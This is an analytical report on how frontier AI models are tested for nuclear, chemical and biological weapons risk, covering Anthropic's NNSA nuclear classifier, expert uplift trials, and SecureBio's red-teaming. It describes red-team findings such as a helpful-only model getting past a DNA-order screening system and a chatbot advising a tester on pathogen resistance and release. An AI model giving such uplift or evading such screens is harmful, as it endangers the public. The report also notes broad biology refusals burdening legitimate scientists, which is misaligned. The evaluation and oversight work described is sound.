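It is also unclear whether the NNSA has a similar arrangement with any other developer. In March 2025, Anthropic called its arrangement the first of its kind. OpenAI's May 2026 policy still describes engagement with national security stakeholders as a plan. Anthropic has offered its approach to the rest of the industry through the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. Sharing methods is useful, but for classified testing each developer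 would still need its own agreement with the government and a copy of its model on an approved system.

### The tester as a customer

The Energy Department buys the kind of AI model that the NNSA tests. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore, one of the NNSA's weapons laboratories, would make Claude available to about 10,000 staff for work that included nuclear deterrence. The department's Lawrence Berkeley laboratory was also using or trying out Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). OpenAI similarly announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for researchers at the three weapons laboratories.

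Anthropic and the department expanded their ties in December 2025, when they announced a multi-year partnership under the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science. The partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories, and Anthropic hoped to supply its own engineers as well as Claude. The company listed the nuclear classifier, a safety project, alongside the Livermore roll-out as its past work with the department.

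One could object that the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, has reasons to avoid bad news. Its scientists want the models, and its leaders have promised that AI will speed up research. A finding that Claude could help someone build a bomb would embarrass them. No public evidence shows that this influenced the NNSA's tests, but the results are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence if it existed.

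The conflict of interest is probably weaker than it appears. The department pays Anthropic for Claude, so it doesn't have a contractor's incentive to please a client and win repeat business. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is one of the NNSA's main jobs, and it would share the blame if it missed something. A bad result also wouldn't necessarily end the laboratories' access, because Anthropic could restrict the public version's answers while cleared scientists kept their access.

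Political pressure seems a more serious worry. The February order showed that a president can turn the whole department against a supplier in a day, over a dispute unrelated to the safety tests. An official could exaggerate a secret finding to punish a company, or suppress one to protect it.

The usual reply is that nobody else has the knowledge to do the job, which is largely true within the United States because of the legal limits on Restricted Data and the NNSA's control of the weapons laboratories. The federal taskforce on AI testing includes the Energy Department, so it would probably have to draw on the same experts. Other nuclear-armed governments have comparable knowledge, but they have their own secrecy laws and interests in American technology.

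This is a good argument for having the NNSA mark Claude's answers, but it doesn't rule out outside checks on the NNSA's work. The Energy Department's inspector general, or congressional staff with the right clearances, could review the method without taking part in the tests. They could then confirm publicly which models the NNSA had tested, when, and whether any had passed a threshold that both sides had agreed on beforehand. Publishing a bad result immediately would tell a would-be bomb maker which model to use, so the reviewers could wait until Anthropic had fixed the problem or withdrawn the model.

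## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

The nuclear classifier is the only product of the NNSA's work with Claude for which Anthropic has published test results. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025 as a joint project with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. It is meant to pick out the few people who seem to want help with a nuclear weapon from the many who ask Claude about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The published results come from a small test on invented conversations, so although they look excellent, they are a poor guide to how often the classifier is right when it flags a real user.

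### From a list of warning signs to a classifier

The project started from a list of warning signs that the NNSA had written in a form it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic hasn't published the list, which is sensible because a would-be bomb maker could use it to avoid detection.

The need to share the list probably also weakened it. Some questions would worry only someone who knows a secret, because they touch on a detail that looks trivial but isn't. NNSA staff could hardly include such a question without revealing that the detail matters. The classifier is therefore likely to be better at spotting questions that would alarm any nuclear engineer than those that only the NNSA's more unusual knowledge would flag as worrying.

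Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time. The company hasn't explained how. The teams might have given a language model the written criteria and had it score each conversation, or trained a model on labelled examples.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier in response to their comments and repeated the cycle.

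Checking labels in this way reveals less than grading a model's technical answers. An official who agrees that a question is harmful confirms that the topic is sensitive, which is often obvious, but doesn't confirm that any particular answer is correct. Some risk remains, because if an NNSA official changes the label on an innocent-looking question from "benign" to "harmful", Anthropic learns that the question touches on something worth hiding.

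### Why the test conversations were synthetic

The natural way to test such a classifier is to run it on real conversations and have experts label the same ones. This would have required Anthropic to show users' chats to a national security agency, but it had to protect its users' data. The NNSA also had to keep some of its information classified. Anthropic described reconciling these requirements as harder than the technical work.

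Synthetic conversations let Anthropic and the NNSA test the classifier without using real users' messages or revealing secrets. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts, and an Anthropic spokesperson cited privacy as the reason for not using real ones. The company thinks similar partnerships could work in other areas of national security. The method should work wherever one side can describe its concerns in general terms and the other can invent plausible examples.

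Synthetic prompts are less realistic than real conversations. People who write test prompts tend to make the harmful ones obviously harmful, whereas a scientist working for a hostile state might ask a series of routine questions and give a respectable reason for each. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges and that real traffic was more complex.

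The test was also somewhat circular because the list of warning signs and the example prompts both came from the NNSA. It mainly measured how well the classifier reproduced the part of the NNSA's thinking that the agency could share. If the list and the prompts both left out a type of dangerous conversation, the classifier's failure to catch it would not have lowered the score.

### What the test results can support

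In the August 2025 test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The two kinds of error are easy to confuse, and Axios had to correct its story after reporting that the missed 5.2% were benign conversations labelled harmful.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of harmful and benign prompts, but the percentages make it possible to estimate. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful:

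harmful share = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

For 300 prompts, this gives about 220 harmful ones and only about 80 benign ones. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful prompts. Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the true harmful share could be about two percentage points higher or lower.

A perfect score on 80 benign prompts is consistent with a false-positive rate of a few percent. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of benign conversations, its chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them is (1 − *p*)^80. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%, so the test rules out only rates above that with 95% confidence. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign conversation in 50 would have a one-in-five chance of a perfect score. The detection rate is uncertain too, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

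Even these ranges assume the prompts resembled a random sample of real conversations, which they did not. Anthropic also hasn't said whether it used fresh prompts for the final round. If it kept revising the classifier against the same prompts, the score would partly reflect tuning to those prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, which could inflate the score in the same way, but Anthropic mentions using them only for testing.

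Anthropic called the results preliminary but said they suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty invented examples are too few to support that conclusion.

### Why most flags could be false

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but the proportion in real traffic must be far smaller, which greatly affects how likely a flagged conversation is to be harmful. Anthropic says nuclear conversations are rare but hasn't published how many of them are harmful, so any calculation of that likelihood has to assume a rate.

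If a million conversations touched on nuclear topics and one in 10,000 was harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful conversations at its published detection rate. The number of false flags would depend on the false-positive rate, which the test measured only roughly.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
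| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The published test can't distinguish between these four rates. A flag would be about as likely to be right as wrong only at the lowest rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 benign conversations without an error.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful conversations. If one in 100 were harmful, about half the flags would be correct even with a false-positive rate of 1%. But it seems very unlikely that one in 100 people who discuss nuclear topics with Claude is trying to build a bomb.

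Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, so they give anyone who tests positive a second test. Anthropic's second test is "hierarchical summarization", which reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context than the classifier. Suppose this step clears 99% of the false flags but also wrongly clears 10% of the correct ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the 10,000 false flags would fall to 100 and the 95 correct ones to about 85, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct.

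Anthropic hasn't published error rates for this step, and the real improvement may be smaller. Both steps could make the same mistakes, such as treating a graduate student's well-informed questions as suspicious whether they are reviewed individually or as a group. The second step also can't catch harmful conversations that the classifier missed, because it reviews only what the classifier flags.

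The harm from a false flag depends on how the flag is used. If the classifier blocked Claude's replies, it could interrupt a hundred or more innocent users for every harmful one. If it only sends conversations for review, most users will never notice, but Anthropic will have examined conversations it had no good reason to suspect. Anthropic described the classifier as monitoring traffic, which is the milder use.

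### Findings from real conversations

Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had drawn public attention to nuclear weapons, presumably including the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The summarization step then correctly identified these conversations as harmless discussions of the news.

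The episode suggests that false flags come in bursts, because a single news story can prompt many similar conversations and a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge others. An error rate measured in a quiet month could therefore understate the rate during a crisis. False flags in a burst are probably easier to clear than isolated ones, such as a flag on a novelist researching a plot, because reviewers can compare many conversations about the same event.

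The only correct flags that Anthropic described were for prompts from its own staff, red teamers who didn't know about the classifier and were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of routine testing. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But deliberately worrying prompts are probably easier to catch than prompts from someone trying to look innocent. Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it did not publish the number of flags, the share that proved correct or any case of a real user seeking help with a nuclear weapon.

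Anthropic's later reporting doesn't fill this gap. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas include biological misuse and conventional weapons development but not nuclear weapons. Perhaps very few people try to use Claude to develop nuclear weapons. However, the company selected only the most notable and novel cases, and it might prefer to keep a nuclear case quiet. It also could not report an attempt it had failed to detect.

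### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf makes a more basic criticism, that the classifier has nothing to protect. Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theater, because a language model is only as good as its training data and Claude has no nuclear secrets to reveal if it never had access to any.

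Khlaaf had stated a stronger form of this premise before. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) write that deep neural networks, the technology behind models such as Claude, cannot solve tasks outside their training data. They consider the threat of AI-assisted CBRN weapons hypothetical and argue that the focus on it has distracted policymakers from military uses of AI that already endanger civilians, such as surveillance and target selection.

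*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) also argues that AI red teaming, the method behind safeguards like this one, looks for harmful outputs without specifying the context in which to judge the harm, and that the resulting safeguards are brittle. It adds that AI systems escape independent scrutiny when companies keep their development secret and militaries keep their use secret. The paper is about AI in military systems, but its point about secrecy applies here too, because outsiders don't have the list of warning signs or the test prompts and so can't repeat the work.

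Anthropic explained why it built the classifier in its original announcement, which was not a response to Khlaaf. It noted that the physics behind nuclear reactors can also be used for weapons, and argued that as models become more capable, developers need to keep checking whether the models can provide dangerous technical knowledge. On this view, the classifier is worth having even if Claude knew no secrets in 2025, because a later model might work some out.

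This is a reasonable case for a precaution, especially a cheap one, though the public evidence doesn't show whether Claude needed it yet.

### Whether a model could infer the secrets

Khlaaf's objection is much weaker if a model can work out secrets from public information, as the Livermore physicists and Howard Morland appear to have done. Zhang and Henderson add the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information.

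Phillips, who described himself as a below-average physics student, wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could design a nuclear weapon. The government classified his work, which suggests officials considered it sensitive but doesn't show that the weapon would have worked. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model becomes more likely to reach the legal threshold for nuclear secrets as its general abilities approach those of a physics undergraduate. They want government tests to cover AI systems that can do scientific research on their own and might reconstruct secrets by using other tools.

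Recent results also fit poorly with the claim that models can't go beyond their training data. Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in classified government systems that it had presumably never seen, so it must have applied general knowledge to a new case.

Khlaaf and colleagues warn that military capabilities may emerge from data already inside commercial models, including personal information. They worry that data collected for purposes such as advertising can also help identify targets. Working out a weapon design from published physics takes more reasoning than identifying targets this way, but in both cases the danger comes from combining ordinary information.

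A model's success at finding software flaws doesn't show that it could design a nuclear weapon. A model can often test an attack on software immediately and try again if it fails. It can't test a nuclear weapon this way, and some of what the weapons laboratories know comes from test explosions and measurements that reasoning alone can't replace. A model working from open sources couldn't confirm that its design would work, just as the Livermore physicists couldn't.

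Khlaaf is therefore probably right that Claude held few, if any, real nuclear secrets in 2025. If the NNSA found none, that might reflect the model's training data more than the thoroughness of the NNSA's search. But a model without secret training data may still need a safeguard, and the case for one gets stronger as models become better at reasoning.

The classifier could also be useful even if Claude's answers would not help anyone build a weapon, because it can draw attention to a person who is seeking one. In the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, it shared intelligence with the authorities where it considered this appropriate. If it did the same with conversations flagged by the nuclear classifier, false positives would become more serious, because an innocent user could come under official suspicion.

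Khlaaf's premise points to a different safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an option alongside classifiers, but considers its effectiveness an open question. Removing known secrets also wouldn't stop a model from inferring them from the public science that remained. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and intervene at later stages of weapons development. Tighter control of nuclear material would be one way to do so.

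### Adoption by other developers

No other developer has publicly said that it uses the NNSA's list or a classifier based on it, more than a year after Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's January 2026 paper on nuclear security mentioned classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard, but it didn't report that a second company had built one. Companies may have shared more in private, because the Forum publishes material from its nuclear programme only after experts review it for possible hazards.

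An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, which seems optimistic. A company could copy the general method, but it would presumably need the NNSA's permission to use the list and NNSA staff to check the labels. Anthropic itself presented the method as one for developers to use in partnership with the NNSA. The tool would be of little use for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor conversations on other people's computers.

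A company might also be able to build a similar classifier without the NNSA. Nuclear specialists could list warning signs from public knowledge, and most of the obvious ones would probably match the NNSA's. To find out how much the government's list adds, Anthropic could build a second classifier from such a public list and compare the two on new prompts labelled by NNSA staff. The agency would only need to publish the two scores, but neither it nor Anthropic has published such a comparison.

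## Chemical and biological tests bought from private experts

Developers test for chemical and biological risk mostly with their own staff and hired experts, which makes this work the best available comparison with the NNSA's nuclear tests. American and British government institutes test some of the same models, but the developers' published reasoning relies mainly on private evidence. That evidence shows fairly clearly that recent models greatly help trained scientists. It is much weaker on whether weapons planned with a model would work and on who is likely to try to build them.

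### Thresholds for known and new weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version and has classifiers that restrict work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those limits and is available only to vetted partners. In the models' system card, Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

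CB-1, the company's earlier, lower threshold, concerns known chemical and biological weapons and covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists and take a new agent from design to release. OpenAI's two thresholds are similar. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

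CB-1 is easier to test privately than CB-2. The tester has to know where beginners go wrong, and many experienced laboratory scientists do. For CB-2, the tester has to judge whether a design that nobody has made would work, and whether only a handful of people could have come up with it. Very few people, in government or outside it, are qualified to do this.

### Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5

For CB-1, Anthropic used automated tests as well as expert panels. One of the automated tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions that the non-profit SecureBio helped to develop. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56%, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. On two long planning tasks, the model scored 0.91 and 0.77. Anthropic considers a score of 0.80 notable. Some earlier models did slightly better on the task where Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic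 attributed this to shorter answers that skipped small steps credited by the marking scheme, rather than to a decline in capability.

Four further tests bear mainly on CB-2:

| Test | Who took part | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Biological scenario trial | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled chatbot user | None reported |
| Chemical trial | Seven PhD chemists with the model, working alone | Three PhD chemists with only the internet |
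| 16-hour exercise | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models | Three specialists and three generalists, all with the model |
| Sequence design | Mythos 5 alone, in eight attempts | 57 people who had taken the same test |

In the biological trial, the teams used a helpful-only version of the model to construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, with the most help on delivery and the least on acquisition and production. All five teams chose the same broad class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

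This is reassuring, but five teams are too few to rule out much. If 45% of such teams could produce a plan without critical gaps, all five would still fail about one time in 20. The plans were also not fully independent. The teams used the same model and chose the same class of agent, so a flaw in one plan was likely to appear in the others.

The teams' reports of uplift also call for some caution because few civilians have practical experience delivering such a weapon. Participants may have felt most helped at the step where they were least able to notice mistakes. In its September 2026 card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

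The chemical trial had a control group, and outside experts graded the work. Anthropic reports that chemists with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, though the overall uplift was moderate. Participants thought the model had made up for expertise they lacked. Their plans were plausible on paper but depended on physics that nobody had checked, and the model couldn't solve the problems of production at scale.

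Ten people are enough to detect a large effect, though not to measure its size. If the model made no difference, the three people in the control group would get the three lowest scores by luck only once in 120 trials, because there are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. That result would be good evidence that the model helped, but Anthropic gives no individual scores, so outsiders can't tell whether it happened. With only three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could also make the model look much more useful than it is.

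### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic considers the 16-hour exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2. The task, protecting rice against a fictional engineered version of a fungus, was harmless but required some of the same skills as weapons work. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the disease in the exercise, and three were general microbiologists.

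Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic inferred that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

The result fits that reading, but also several others. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. More importantly, every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Perhaps their knowledge would not have helped much on this task anyway. The graders' estimate of 40 to 95 days partly addresses this problem, but it is an opinion rather than a measurement.

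Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, two of them specialists. This time the specialist teams did slightly better. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

The model had improved slightly and the generalists had done slightly worse, which suggests that the exact order of the teams was mostly due to chance. Together, the two exercises support the more modest conclusion Anthropic drew in September, that generalists with the model largely close the gap with specialists, who keep a small edge because they notice technical problems the model misses. For example, a specialist might see that two useful genes interfere with each other when the model hasn't flagged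 it.

### The comparison with 57 people

The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the sequence-design test. The model receives RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, then must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same test to 57 people since 2018, apparently as job candidates, and describes them as from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning and biology.

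On average, Mythos 5 beat the 75th percentile of the human participants at design and the 90th percentile at prediction. One of its eight design attempts beat the best human result. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

This test has by far the largest sample of the four and is the least related to weapons. Anthropic calls the skill it measures necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences. Many people can safely take a test like this one. A realistic weapons exercise needs screened experts, several days of their time and careful handling of what they write, so the tests closest to the real danger have the smallest samples.

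The model may also have had too little time and money. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September card, notes that the model's allowance of a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) was worth $50. A scientist in the field earns the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour, and the human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that people received two to ten times the model's resources. Multiplying their own figures for pay and hours gives six to fifteen times, though the model also had a specialized processor. A larger budget might well have raised the model's score.

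### What a panel of three can show

Anthropic uses an uplift scale from 0 to 4 for expert red teaming. A 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, a 3 means it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. In September, two of three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

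Nobody can tell from three scores whether the third chemist was harsh, unlucky, poor at prompting or right. The outside reviewers object that the whole CB-2 judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, although they agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold.

Small panels are more useful for finding faults than for producing averages. If a chemist catches the model confidently inventing a quantity, that one case is enough to show that it does so. In both June and September, red teamers found overly optimistic plans, wrong numbers and few original ideas. The model tended to build on whatever users proposed, and in June it sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Agreement across different people, tasks and months is stronger evidence than any individual score.

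### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic ran most of its tests itself. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.6 Sol before a limited release on 26 June 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which SecureBio published itself, OpenAI turned off its biological content filters and provided a helpful-only version of the model. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods.

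SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with four sets of difficult questions, three tests of long tasks using software tools, and conversations with SecureBio's specialists. The model outscored every human expert on all four question sets. On the hardest, which covers knowledge that only a handful of people have, it scored 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. The helpful-only version also reliably found a way past a commercial system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The method was already known and would be inconvenient to use. The version with safeguards refused the task.

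The specialists concluded that the model gave experts meaningful help with work that could be used for good or harm, but that it still needed people because its judgement was limited. Anthropic's panels said something similar about a different company's model.

Private testers can create the kind of answer key that only a government could supply for nuclear weapons. In an earlier test of GPT-5.5, SecureBio gave the model a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched a study that had not yet been published. An unpublished result works as well as a classified one for testing, because the marker knows the result and the model cannot have read it, but no law prevents the marker from sharing an unpublished result with the company.

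That earlier test also shows how much these tests depend on the developer. SecureBio had the model for one week in April 2026, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking to it. Although the content filters were off, the model itself refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio struggled to draw conclusions from them. The helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol removed much of this problem.

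SecureBio has published unwelcome results even though it depends on access. After the limited release, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards and found that the system refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. The best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts.

Claims that a model "outperforms experts" depend on which experts took the test. For *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio built a set of tasks and recruited 9 to 13 qualified biologists for each one. The biologists received $200 per task and had up to five hours, so their pay could be as low as $40 an hour. Their mean scores were between 20% and 33%, and every model tested beat the median. That is an achievement for the models, but the best-qualified people were probably not working at that rate.

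The same paper contains a rare check in a real laboratory. An older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a robot that handles liquids, and a person passed any error messages back to the model. The robot correctly assembled harmless DNA in all three attempts, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. Computer tests can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

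### Gryphon Scientific and the market for government experience

Some private testers have worked on national security problems. OpenAI says in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it chose the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for its experience with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. The firm helped write long-form questions, with detailed marking schemes, about five stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to release. OpenAI then had one of its own models mark the answers and checked the results against a trusted biosecurity expert's judgment.

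Gryphon also helped OpenAI write 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge. To answer some, a person would have to know people in the field or track down a paper's authors. Others are about problems that only someone who has tried the procedure would recognize. None of the questions has appeared online.

OpenAI was still using the 60 questions in July 2026, so it had turned Gryphon's experience into a test it could keep and reuse. A company could not do this with Restricted Data. Gryphon's staff presumably could not pass on classified facts either, but in biology they could still tell OpenAI a great deal about which steps tend to fail, which questions are worth asking and what a competent answer looks like.

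However, OpenAI thinks the test may no longer distinguish between its best models. It set its warning level at 80%, based on the most common expert answer to each question. Terra, a smaller model than Sol, had the highest score in the GPT-5.6 family at 84.1%, two or three questions above that level. The score includes refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model. Developers that buy tests of this kind have to keep buying new ones as their models improve.

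The supply of such people seems to be growing. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Some people with official experience also work on the problem outside government. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed the White House in 2023 with a box of unassembled ingredients that a chatbot had helped choose.

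### Confidentiality in private testing

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot described how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it, and gave advice he had not thought to ask for. Relman declined to name the chatbot in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He said the company had added some safeguards after his tests, but that they were insufficient.

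The public therefore knows that an expert found a serious problem in a developer's product and was unhappy with the fix, but not whose product it was or whether a later version is safer. Another developer whose product has the same weakness can learn little from the case.

The NNSA gives Anthropic only a summary of its test results, whereas Relman's client could presumably read every word of his conversations. Private confidentiality keeps the details from the public but gives engineers the evidence they need to fix the model. That is better for safety, but it may be no better for accountability, because the company decides both what counts as a fix and who hears about it.

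A contract is easier to change than a secrecy law. OpenAI allowed SecureBio to publish its methods, scores and criticisms. There are good reasons to keep some details private, and Relman himself asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen. But an agreement could bar testers from describing an attack while letting them name the product and say whether they thought the problem had been fixed.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it did give outside testers access for other risks. The *Review* found this highly concerning. It suggests that an outside body could at least examine all the non-public evidence, ask questions and publish its opinion, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports. This would cost much less than new trials and would also help with disputes over marking, which are common even when the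 transcripts are available. Several scientists showed the *Times* conversations that alarmed them, but the companies replied that the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm.

### What hired experts could not supply

The most obvious gap is work with dangerous agents. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test empirically whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced would work. As substitutes, it used a crop disease, undisclosed RNA and a harmless virus used in gene therapy. A government laboratory with high containment could go further, at least with known agents. But part of the gap will remain whoever does the testing, because even a government should not build a new biological weapon to find out whether a model's design works, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing such weapons.

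A less visible gap in private testing is knowledge from past state weapons programmes. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of America's most secure laboratories, told the *Times* that experienced actors often have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. States with such programmes learned about this second step through years of trials, and some of their records are still classified. Private experts have to judge feasibility from published history and their own experience. In some of Anthropic's red teaming, the experts who developed the attack scenarios with the model also graded the scenarios' feasibility.

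Developers also lack the government's knowledge of who wants these weapons now. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the public version of the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological programmes. Liu and colleagues recommend drawing on records of past bioterrorist attempts, which is sensible, but testers can learn little from them about people who haven't been caught.

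A case in India shows how little a company can know about suspected misuse of its products. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor in August 2025 on suspicion of plotting an attack with the toxin ricin, and an investigator told the *Times* that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI, relying on "public reports", said he had looked for information already available online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

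### Whether the gaps changed the conclusions

For known weapons, these tests probably made little difference to the safeguards. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5 reaches CB-1, but treats it as though it does. As a precaution, OpenAI likewise treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High, and says laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. Better evidence might allow the companies to relax some restrictions, or show that they need stronger ones.

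The judgement on new weapons is more open to error. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but is close to it, and called this much less clear than for earlier models. Its main reasons were the model's lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, which hired experts could observe directly. But Anthropic also said that both limitations were harder to assess because the designs could not be tested. If some of the designs would work, the model is closer to the threshold than the experts' opinions suggest.

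Anthropic was again cautious and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either, but it kept the expanded safeguards because of the model's advanced abilities in biology. Much of the burden falls on legitimate biologists, who lose access to help that might have been safe.

OpenAI's approach to its Critical threshold leaves more room for error. OpenAI assumes that designing new pathogens is an important bottleneck and uses three design tests to measure progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the warning level on all three, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. For two of the tests, OpenAI set that level using a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own staff. If Kuhn is right that turning an agent into a weapon is often the harder part, a model could become much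 more dangerous without doing any better on these tests. People with access to the records of past programmes would be well placed to judge whether OpenAI has chosen the right bottleneck.

Hired scientists can help least with Anthropic's assumptions about hostile states. The company believes a sophisticated state that made a determined effort would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model's weights. It doesn't currently think such states are making this a priority, and it rates the overall risk from new weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. Anthropic can watch its own networks for intruders and read public reports, but an intelligence agency is much more likely to know what another government intends to steal.

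## The Los Alamos laboratory experiment with OpenAI

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos, one of the NNSA's weapons laboratories, announced an experiment on how much a model helps people do practical laboratory work. The published version had only ten volunteers and apparently used no classified information. The volunteers with ChatGPT did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. By the summer of 2025 a private group was running a trial 15 times as large, so OpenAI probably did not need a national laboratory for this kind of test.

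### The plan for a test at the bench

OpenAI had previously found that GPT-4 gave people "mild uplift" in finding information relevant to biological threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*. Participants in those tests did written tasks and exchanged only text with the model. OpenAI (2024) explained that these tests did not measure the skill needed for hands-on lab work. A person might easily know that a sample needs mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules, and write out the steps, but find it much harder to carry them out correctly with real samples.

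OpenAI planned to test both experts and novices on a harmless procedure that would stand in for more worrying work. Participants would use GPT-4o, which could handle images and speech, so a beginner could point a camera at an unfamiliar machine and ask what to do. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) described the study as the first to test such models in a laboratory. Its announcement mentioned only expert participants, but the final study included only novices, and they used text.

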